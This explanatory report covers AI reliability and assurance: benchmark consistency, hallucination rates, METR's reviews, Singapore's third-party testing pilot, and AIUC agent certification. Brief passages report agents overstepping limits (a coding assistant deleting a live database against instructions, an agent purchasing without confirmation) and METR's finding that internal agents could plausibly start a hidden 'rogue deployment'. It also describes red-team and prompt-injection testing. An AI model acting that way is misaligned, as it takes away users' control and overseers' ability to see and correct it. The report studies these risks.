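| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the strict measure of dependability. On that measure, Fable 5.1, the subject of the September system card, scored about 50%, and its November successor, whose version number is only slightly higher, scored 74%.

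If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been random, its strict score would have been about 70% (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. This helps customers, because they can find consistent mistakes in a trial and their staff can keep such cases away from the model. A mistake that happens one time in six is much harder to catch. Averaged over the 18 models, consistent and occasional mistakes each accounted for about half of the shortfall.

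Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions to trip models up and kept only those that at least one model on a panel had got wrong, so failures are more common here than in ordinary office work. The final panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. This mix may have let through more questions that suit OpenAI's newer models, so I would not put much weight on the ranking. People also made mistakes. A person working alone got about 91% of the original questions right, though the volunteers were not asked to answer 16 times.

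The averages also hide differences that are useful to customers. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure for text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% for those with images. Choosing a cheaper setting can also reduce dependability more than a buyer would expect. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when the researchers turned its reasoning effort from high to low.

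A model can also be unreliable because it guesses when it should admit that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed at, out of those it could not answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to two of the firm's posts, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

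The rate covers only the questions a model can't answer correctly, though it is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose one model knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest. It gives about 24 wrong answers, which is 28% of the answers it gives. Another model knows only 40 but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. It gives two or three wrong answers, about 6% of the answers it gives, and leaves 58 questions unanswered. The first model would rank well ahead on accuracy, but a law firm might reasonably prefer the second because fewer of its answers are false.

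GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam and the most likely of these four to guess. A buyer choosing the most reliable model therefore has to decide whether inconsistent answers or guesses would do more harm.

### Evidence that higher scores carry over

Benchmark gains do reflect some real improvement in ability. The research group Epoch AI merges results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which works because models that do well on one hard test generally do well on others. A developer can tune a model for a single leaderboard much more easily than for all of them. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record at the time, and GPT-6 Astra at 169. On the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam, however, GPT-6 Astra came fourth and Fable 5.2 ninth, so a model with greater general ability can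 be less dependable on simple tasks.

The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. Models with near-perfect scores on FrontierMath, which Epoch also created, have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with Claude and checked line by line by a computer. Contamination cannot explain this result, because nobody had found a proof that the training text could have included.

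Anthropic says that Mythos 5, with only high-level direction from people, trained a scientific model that was 100 times smaller than one recently published in *Science* and outperformed it. Anthropic sells Mythos 5 and had not yet published the results when it made the claim. In METR's review of coding changes, maintainers accepted more changes from newer models than from older ones, although acceptance seems to have risen more slowly than benchmark scores.

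Proofs and code are easier to check than much office work. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard a hundred failed attempts and keep the one that works, so the model's best performance is what counts. A company that lets a model answer customers' letters bears the consequences of every answer, so a score that measures whether the model is right every time is a better guide.

### Outsiders with access

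Customers cannot check a developer's claims about models they are not allowed to use, but a few outside bodies can. In May 2026, METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the sample and wording were too weak to provide much evidence about risk. People who read only Anthropic's report would probably have missed these problems.

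METR then obtained wider access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and unpublished information, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. A system card published with a product is not designed to catch this risk, because the risk begins before the product exists.

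In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

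That reason is plausible, and an outside estimate with redactions is better than none. But it offers a different kind of assurance from Waymo's crash data, which anyone can download to check the calculations. Readers of the estimate have to trust METR's judgement. METR's record of publishing unwelcome findings is a good reason to do so, and an assessor without such a record would deserve less trust even with the same access.

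US government testing raises the same difficulty. In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised plans for voluntary federal cybersecurity tests of advanced models. An executive order in June had called for a classified benchmark and allowed developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggested that banks might treat the tests as a seal of inspection, although the administration had not said what it would measure or disclose. Classifying the benchmark keeps its questions out of training data, but it also prevents a bank from finding out what a model had to do to pass.

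On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole process. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

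The accord does not say who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that agrees to examine only a few controls and then issues a favourable report, which customers could mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

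The auditors will report to the board committee, and customers will see the findings only if a company publishes them. Customers also do not normally see the reports that developers must submit to the EU's AI Office.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in early December the six companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they could start work a month before the companies have settled the standards the auditors are supposed to check.

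## Singapore's trial of third-party testing for generative AI products

A frontier developer tests its model, but most businesses build that model into their own products, along with documents, instructions and filters that the developer's tests do not cover. Each business has to test its product or find someone else to do it.

In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media and technology regulator, and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began a trial of third-party testing called the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It brought together 17 organisations with generative AI products and 16 specialist testing firms. The participants described their methods in unusual detail, and outsiders can learn a good deal from them about how to test such products. Nearly all the results were kept confidential, however, so outsiders can learn very little about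 how well the products worked.

### What surrounds the model

One of the products was a health assistant for the Singaporean public. Speech recognition software first converts a spoken question to text. Other software then masks personal details, filters out harmful content and checks that the question is relevant. A language model turns the question into a search query, the system retrieves passages from a government health website, and a language model writes an answer from them, according to AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025). Another program reads the answer aloud.

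An outdated web page or an overcautious filter can spoil a product's answer even if the model works perfectly. Girme, Miller and colleagues point out in *Eval-driven development*, an account of testing at Airbnb, that retrieval, reasoning, calls to other software and writing can each fail independently. The software around the model can also help, for example when a filter blocks a harmful answer.

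The testing firm Resaro found that the same model could pass hallucination tests in one product and fail them in another, depending on the instructions and the subject (*Resaro's Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*). A company therefore can't assume that a model's good score will carry over to its own product. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* says public benchmarks can be a starting point but rarely cover enough.

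In 12 of the 17 cases, a person was involved in the workflow, such as a bank employee who reviews a draft before a client sees it. The number of errors that reach the client then depends partly on how carefully the employee reads the draft.

### How the pilot worked

Each product in the trial had to be live or intended to go live, and a firm that had neither built nor deployed it had to test the whole application. Nine of the products were in full use, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Fifteen of the 16 testing firms tested products, and the other, Ragas, only gave advice.

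Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it. Some rated each risk on a long list of known AI risks, while others started from what could hurt their users. At least 15 of the 17 were worried about inaccurate or incomplete output. A company that screens job candidates focused on unfair bias and measured it with impact ratios, which compare the rates at which the software selects people from different groups. A company that supplies chatbots to Malaysian public bodies worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities.

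Choosing which risks to test took so long that little time remained for testing. Most firms ran a few hundred test cases, and some deployers left high-priority risks untested. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. The deployers received the results. The organisers "sought no access" to them and published a general report and case studies of the methods.

### Colonoscopy summaries at Changi General Hospital

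Changi General Hospital used a version of Anthropic's Claude to summarise reports on colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel, and laboratory reports on any tissue removed. The summaries also recommended when each patient should have another examination, following US guidelines. The hospital wanted to use the tool widely without a person checking every summary, so it needed an automatic check it could trust. It had tried an off-the-shelf score for summary quality but wanted something better.

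Such a score can give every fact equal weight. A summary that gets the patient's history right but the number of polyps wrong might then score well, although the error could lead to the wrong advice.

The testing firm SoftServe first checked whether the tool had correctly extracted eight key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and then checked its recommendation (AI Verify Foundation, *Medical Report Summarisation*, 2025). The test data were about 100 anonymised reports from the hospital's records, with correct answers supplied by medical experts. Ordinary scripts graded the tool's output. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as a program that could work out what the tool should have recommended, given the facts it had extracted.

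The scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe disclosed that the tool sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Testing the recommendation alone would have missed these errors, because several findings can lead to the same advice. For example, if either a large polyp or many polyps call for an early repeat examination, a tool that miscounts the polyps will still give the right advice for a patient who also has a large one. The same mistake could lead to bad advice for a patient whose polyps are all small.

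The hospital changed its instructions to the model so that the scripts could read the eight facts, but reported no later changes to the product. SoftServe suggested that the tool quote the passage behind each fact and send low-confidence cases to a person.

A hundred reports are also too few to justify dropping human checks. Even if the tool had made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could still be up to 3%, by the rule of three. Errors add up across the eight facts, as they do along Shell's chain of models. The hospital and SoftServe acknowledged that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real reports, and said 1,000 might be needed to predict accuracy in use.

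### The chatbot at Changi Airport

Two firms tested AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot, which answers travellers' questions about check-in, shops and transport. The French company PRISM Eval looked for harmful answers in six areas, including illegal activities and hate. The US company Guardrails AI looked for hallucinations, toxic language and over-refusal, which means declining questions the chatbot has the information to answer.

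PRISM Eval's software sent the chatbot about 27,000 hostile prompts, adjusting them in response to its answers. A language model graded each reply from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, full compliance with detailed harmful information. A score of 3 or more counted as a failure, and the main measure was the average number of steps needed to produce one. The results show how hard the chatbot is to misuse. They can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will see a harmful answer, because the prompts were not a sample of travellers' questions.

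Guardrails AI simulated ordinary conversations, about 100 on each topic, using the airport's information. To find hallucinations, its grader split each reply into separate claims and checked each one against that information. This method is sensible, but it can't detect errors in the source. If the airport's records gave the old location of a shop that had moved, and the chatbot repeated it, the grader would mark the answer correct.

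The airport and PRISM Eval planned a baseline test, improvements to the chatbot and a second test. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) does not describe the improvements or give scores from either round, so readers cannot tell whether the chatbot got better. The firms also had no accepted standard for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so the airport judged the results by its own expectations.

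The case study calls 100 conversations per topic statistically robust, but even a perfect result would only limit the failure rate to 3%, as with the hospital's 100 reports. In an essay for the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, wrote that about 10,000 prompts would catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that happens 0.01% of the time. That level of confidence actually requires about 92,000 prompts. The chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 trials is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, so a test of that size would catch the problem only 63% of the time.

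### Making test data for one product

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or making suitable test data. Public benchmarks contain nothing about an airport's shops, new products have few past users, and privacy rules restrict the use of real records.

Resaro had no data from the software's clients when it tested FinMate, an assistant for investigating suspected money laundering, so it invented alerts. Because Resaro had created the facts in each alert, it knew what a correct summary should contain. It could then measure precision (here, the share of the summary's facts that were right) and recall (the share of the alert's facts that the summary included).

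Resaro used 400 of these summaries, according to AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025). Of these, 200 were in English and covered alerts involving different numbers of people, and 100 were in Mandarin. The other 100 came from deliberately damaged data, with misspelt names, negative ages or contradictory fields. Resaro also wrote 300 questions for FinMate's chatbot, some of which asked for information that the investigator was not allowed to see.

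Invented data let a tester include rare cases on purpose, but they reflect the tester's idea of what users do. AIDX, which tested the health assistant, found that hostile prompts often did not resemble real behaviour. For a road safety chatbot, another firm had a language model write questions from the document that the chatbot used. This is quick, but the questions probably share the document's vocabulary and nearly always have an answer in it, which makes them easier than many real ones.

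Specialised subjects are even harder to test. In 2026, Resaro tested LawNet AI, a legal research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law. Resaro reports in *Grounding Legal Research* that a small change in the wording of a legal question can change the correct answer, and that a newer decision can replace an older one. A general-purpose question generator will miss both unless a lawyer checks its output.

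### A language model as grader

Scripts can compare dates and amounts, but they can't easily judge whether an email is coherent. Human experts can, but they are slow and expensive. Most of the pilot's testers therefore had a language model grade at least some of the output.

One test, for example, covered a Standard Chartered tool that drafted emails to wealthy clients for the bank's relationship managers, using each client's details and the bank's view of the markets. The consultancy PwC turned the bank's instructions to the tool into a list of requirements, such as avoiding language that promises a return. A grading model checked each draft against every requirement, and the draft's score was the share it met. The grading model also compared the drafts with the client data to find contradictions and invented facts.

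A checklist gives the grader narrower questions than "Is this a good email?", which probably makes the grader's answers more consistent. But PwC took the requirements from the tool's own instructions, so any rule the bank forgot to put in those instructions would also be missing from that part of the test.

AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) estimates that the bank spent about 100 hours on the test and PwC about 520. Using the language models cost a few hundred dollars. With automatic grading, marking each extra email took little work, but people still had to invent the clients, write the grader's instructions and check its work.

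PwC checked the grader against human experts on a subset of the drafts. The simplest measure of such a check is the percentage of drafts on which they agree, but it can be misleading when most drafts are good. Suppose that an expert and a grader mark the same 100 emails:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 86 | 6 | 92 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

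They agree on 90 emails. A grader that passed every email without reading it would also agree with the expert on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It equals

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the two marked at random but kept their overall pass rates, they would both pass an email 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8% of the time and both fail it 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 83.6%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. Kappa would be 1 for perfect agreement and is 0 for the grader that passes everything.

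The human markers in Stanford's test of legal research tools agreed on only 85% of answers, but they had three categories to choose from. If they had used each category equally often, they would have agreed on 33% of answers by chance, and kappa would have been about 0.78, twice the figure for the emails.

Kappa gives a missed bad email and a false alarm the same weight, so testers should publish the whole table. In this table, the grader caught only four of the ten bad emails. Such a grader would also understate improvements. If the bank cut the share of bad emails from 10% to 5%, the share of emails the grader failed would drop only from 8% to about 6%.

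Neither the bank nor the airport published a figure for how well the graders agreed with human marks. Guardrails AI adjusted its graders over three or four rounds until they matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport, then had its own staff review a sample. Agreement will be higher on the examples used to adjust the graders than on new ones, so a tester should set aside some human-marked examples for the final check. The human marks can also be wrong, as they were when government lawyers missed provisions in the 50-state legal test.

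Graders also have known biases towards longer answers, the first of two answers they see, and text from models like themselves. Scoring each answer separately avoids the order bias, and using a grader from a different developer can reduce the bias towards similar models. In the pilot's main report, PwC's Leigh Bates warned of bias towards related models but said PwC had not observed it in its own tests so far, which is only mild reassurance without figures.

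### Inside the application, and what counts as good enough

The organisers advised firms to test the steps inside a product as well as its final answer, as SoftServe did at the hospital. The benefit is clearest in one of the few published results. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* describes a legal research assistant whose users and tests match those of LawNet AI. The assistant scored high on faithfulness, the share of its claims that the retrieved documents supported, but its search often failed to find the most relevant documents. A lawyer could get an answer that accurately reflected its sources and still left out the leading case. A single accuracy score would have revealed a problem, but not whether the engineers should fix the search or the model.

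Even "faithfulness" needs a definition, because it can mean that the documents support every claim in an answer or only that they contradict none. If the documents give only a lounge's opening hours and the chatbot adds that the lounge serves breakfast, the answer fails under the first definition and passes under the second.

Deployers then have to decide what score is good enough. AIDX graded the health assistant's replies from 1 to 5 and warned that an overall score of 4.9 could still hide critical risks. A simple average of 4.9 over 500 replies could include 12 that fully complied with a harmful request.

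Resaro's answer is a framework called the AI Solutions Quality Index. The deployer and the tester agree on around 15 questions about quality that a manager can understand, and describe five levels of performance for each, from A to E. The deployer chooses the level it needs on each question, and each question corresponds to tests that a computer can repeat. Resaro does not combine the grades, so good accuracy can't offset weak security in the way that other results offset missed knives in the published average for Evolv's scanner.

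The interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg used 12 such questions for a chatbot about crime statistics, which it planned to launch weeks before an election. The minister relied on the grades when deciding to launch it, and Resaro says the chatbot has since performed as expected. Resaro sells the testing and did not publish the grades. The framework usefully requires deployers to state their requirements clearly, but deployers still choose those requirements. A letter grade can also obscure how few cases it is based on.

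### From pilot to sandbox

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The sandbox gives companies guidance and access to a testing firm, rather than relaxing the law for them as AI sandboxes in some other countries do. A bill from the US senator Ted Cruz, for example, would offer exceptions from federal rules, according to IAPP's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*.

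By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications, including the original 17 (*AI Verify Foundation's Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*). It had added only 13 in about a year, including an AI hiring agent, an accounting app and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. Three deployers from the pilot, including Changi General Hospital, appear again in AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026), which suggests that they found the testing useful.

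The sandbox tells newcomers to begin with IMDA's Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing applications. The version IMDA put out for consultation in 2025 covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. Users of the kit first decide which risks are relevant and how much testing those risks justify.

Participants in the pilot had also asked for a way to recognise competent testers. On 18 May 2026 Singapore announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, and six firms that had already tested products in the pilot or the sandbox expressed interest. The programme accredits testing firms and does not certify the products they test.

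### What a participant can claim

Deployers volunteer for the sandbox, choose which risks to test and decide whether anyone else sees the results. A company with a weak product can stay out, or take part and test only what the product does well. It is therefore unclear whether such a test can support any claim made to the public.

The organisers say they designed the pilot to learn how deployers saw their risks and how testers measured them, so that standards and accreditation could follow. They did not intend it to judge products. That is a reasonable purpose, and confidentiality probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals. Requiring an outside firm to do the testing also gives deployers a better check than their own developers could.

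But companies do publicize their participation. The software company Unique describes its part in the pilot in its product documentation (*Unique's AI Verify Foundation*). PwC UK's *Building trust in AI* says that PwC independently tested Standard Chartered's tool, "with findings published in a report". The public case study calls the findings confidential, and its disclaimer says readers should not rely on it for any purpose outside the pilot. A customer who saw only PwC's description could easily assume that the tool had passed.

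Accreditation should make testers more likely to be competent and independent, but it will not help the public much if the deployer can still choose an easy test and keep a bad result private. Companies could publish the risks they tested, the important ones they left out, the number of test cases and the pass mark without revealing how to attack the product. Unlike a bank negotiating a software contract, a traveller using AskMax lacks the bargaining power to demand the full report.

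## Certificates and insurance for AI agents

Companies buying AI agents can demand more from the seller than a traveller using an airport chatbot can, and they have begun to ask for certificates. An agent takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund, changing a booking or editing a database, so its mistakes can be harder to undo than a chatbot's wrong answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

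Rune Kvist runs the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched in July 2025 to certify AI agents and arrange insurance for them. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), he argued that the managers who approve purchases of AI agents lack data on how agents fail. A certificate spares each buyer from investigating every seller from scratch. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2025) reported that 63% of senior leaders would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them, though BSI sells such validation.

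AIUC's tests come much closer to measuring an agent's behaviour than older certificates do, but they give a buyer little idea of how often the agent will do its job correctly. AIUC also earns money from both the certificates and the insurance.

### What the older certificates cover

Buyers of business software often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's controls, such as who can open customers' files. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs these reports. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's management system for AI, including its policies, leadership reviews and documentation. Its certificates last three years, with a yearly check, according to Limebear in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article for the voice software company ElevenLabs.

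Neither certificate involves a performance test. *AI Accuracy*, from the audit firm Sensiba, points out that SOC reports focus on IT controls and were never meant to validate an AI system's accuracy. A seller could hold both certificates while its agent sends one refund in ten to the wrong customer. The certificates are still worth having, because a company that handles customer data carelessly is a bad supplier however good its agent is.

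### How a seller gets an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, applies to a particular agent, which the seller chooses. Companies with several agents usually start with the riskiest, according to *What is AIUC-1?* by Sigman (2026), who works for the audit firm Schellman. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the seller also decides what counts as one and which tools and data to include. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser warns buyers that a vague description of the scope usually means the certificate won't cover what they use.

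The standard has 51 requirements, divided into 130 controls. Half of the controls are mandatory, and the rest depend on what the agent does. A voice agent, for example, has to meet requirements that a text-only agent does not. Limebear lists six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The last covers misuse such as cyberattacks.

AIUC's staff compare the seller's policies and safeguards with these requirements and help it fill the gaps. They then test the live version of the agent. Some tests simulate attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Others check for failures that can occur without an attacker, such as invented answers or unsafe use of a tool. AIUC bases the scenarios on real incidents.

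An AIUC-accredited audit firm then reviews the evidence. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks. Schellman was the first accredited firm, Sensiba has provisional accreditation, and BSI offers the audit of operational controls through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Accounts differ on who makes the final decision. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, while Zeltser writes that AIUC issues it and the auditors collect evidence and write reports.

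The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and can update the standard just as often. This is a clear improvement on a yearly audit, but a seller can still switch models between tests. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came out about two months after Fable 5.1.

AIUC has not published a procedure for handling an agent that fails a quarterly test, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from Mindgard, which sells security testing. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

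### What the public can see of ElevenLabs' results

On 11 February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026) announced the first insurance policy backed by an AIUC-1 certificate. The company's voice agents handle customer support, sales and scheduling calls for businesses. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, according to TBPN Digest.

ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, which the company described as "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment". The announcement does not give the share of tests the agents passed, the insurer's name or the policy's payout limit. Limebear says the certification produces pass and fail rates for each category. The certified company receives these rates in an audit report and decides who else reads it.

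A buyer can learn little from the number of tests without the results. If the 5,835 tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417. Even if the agents had passed all 417 tests in a category, their true failure rate on such tests could still be as high as 0.7% by the rule of three, or higher if many scenarios are variations on the same incident.

The scope matters even more here, because businesses have deployed over three million agents on ElevenLabs' platform, each with its own instructions and connections to other software. ElevenLabs says customers start with up to 75% of AIUC-1's requirements already met and can then get their own agents certified. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it did so in four weeks, and its engineers needed less than two hours to configure the tests.

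That is efficient if most of the safeguards are in the shared platform. But the remaining requirements probably include much of what differs between businesses, such as which customer records an agent can open. So a buyer should ask for a certificate that covers the agent it will use.

ElevenLabs also helps AIUC write the requirements for voice agents. It presumably knows better than most how such agents fail, but its own product has to meet those requirements.

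The accounting firm KPMG has had only one internal agent certified, a voice agent that interviews staff to record their expertise. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that certification was "evidence of rigor, but it doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". Other sellers could usefully describe certification in the same way.

### Two agents with the same average

AIUC-1 has four reliability requirements. As Limebear describes them, they call for safeguards against hallucinations, restrictions on unsafe tool calls, and outside testing of both. None sets a minimum success rate for the agent's job, so an agent could resist every simulated attack and still book 10% of flights for the wrong day.

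A success rate would help, but an average can hide large differences in reliability. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, while another always completes 90% of tasks and never completes the rest. Both average 90%. The first has about a 43% chance (0.9 to the eighth power) of completing the same task eight times in a row, while the second does so on 90% of tasks.

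| | Average success | At least one success in eight tries | Eight successes in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Always completes 90% of tasks, never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last column shows pass^8, the chance that an agent succeeds on all eight attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The general measure, pass^k, comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers who want, for example, to cancel a flight. Humanity's First Exam uses the same idea for its strict score.

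The middle column is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The agent that sometimes fails on every task scores higher on this measure. Pass@k suits work where someone can pick the best of several attempts, but a shop whose agent sends refunds without a human check needs pass^k. The other agent always fails on the same tasks, so staff can plan around its failures, as with the consistent mistakes in Humanity's First Exam. If staff don't look for those failures, the agent will fail the same customers every time.

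### How reliable agents are

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They defined twelve measures of reliability across four dimensions, then tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files.

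| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Agents often failed tasks they had already shown they could do |
| Robustness | Reworded requests, made tools fail and changed data formats | Most agents coped with technical faults, but many did worse when requests were reworded |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Newer models' confidence matched their success rates better, but did not always identify the failures |
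| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their behavior varies more from run to run.

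An agent's average confidence can match its success rate without helping staff decide which results to check. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one, staff can't use that confidence to identify the 20% that failed. On the GAIA benchmark, confidence scores from some of the newest models were worse at separating successes from failures than those from earlier models.

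The measures also need to be read alongside accuracy. For a task that an agent completes with probability p, the study's score for consistency of outcomes is

(2p − 1)².

The agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, and one with a 50% chance scores 0. An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1.

The researchers left safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare but severe harm. A certificate that combines many results into a single pass could also hide such harm.

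The study's main analysis used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Those errors had made agents look overconfident, because some correct work was marked wrong. The study also used only one software setup for each benchmark, and its models predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-6.2 Astra's high strict score on Humanity's First Exam does not show that agents have become equally dependable, because that test consists of questions rather than jobs that require tools.

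AIUC's tests concentrate on attacks, which Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded from their study. A buyer needs both kinds of evidence, because an agent can fail when a criminal manipulates it or when an honest customer words a request unusually. The researchers suggest that companies require minimum consistency and safety scores before moving an agent from a trial into regular use, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human approval. AIUC could reasonably add such scores to its standard.

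### A firm with several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. It also helps sellers fix problems before the tests, so it is partly judging its own advice. Sellers choose their own auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step.

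Zeltser compares AIUC-1 certification to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings. A seller that pays for AIUC-1 certification likewise wants to pass, and AIUC wants more sellers to sign up.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if certified agents fail. Kvist told Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, that safer agents could get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, Kvist cited Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company in Philadelphia, which inspected houses, and Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers later funded to test electrical goods.

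The argument is sound for a company that pays the claims itself, but AIUC does not seem to do so. Traditional insurers hold the risk, according to TBPN Digest. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer and earns a commission on policies that a partner issues. Part of that commission may depend on the number of claims. If this is right, AIUC gains from every policy it sells and loses only some of its commission when certified agents fail.

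The insurer that pays the claims has a much stronger reason to insist on good tests. But its financial stake is a much weaker safeguard if it relies on the certificate instead of examining AIUC's results closely.

The insurer's incentive also extends only to the losses that a policy covers. Companies pick their three to five biggest risks to insure, while the certificate deals with many more. If the policy doesn't cover an agent's bias, for instance, the insurer has no financial reason to worry about it. Kvist accepts that private insurers could not absorb the largest AI risks and expects governments to remain the insurers of last resort.

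"It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," Kvist told Goldman. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which checked Waymo's record, is more independent than AIUC because insurers fund it, while AIUC depends on the companies whose agents it tests.

### Too few claims to test the reply

Claims data could show whether AIUC's tests predict losses, but there cannot be much yet because the first policy took effect only in February 2026. Kvist said then that AIUC expected to lose money at first while it gathered data to price the risk more precisely.

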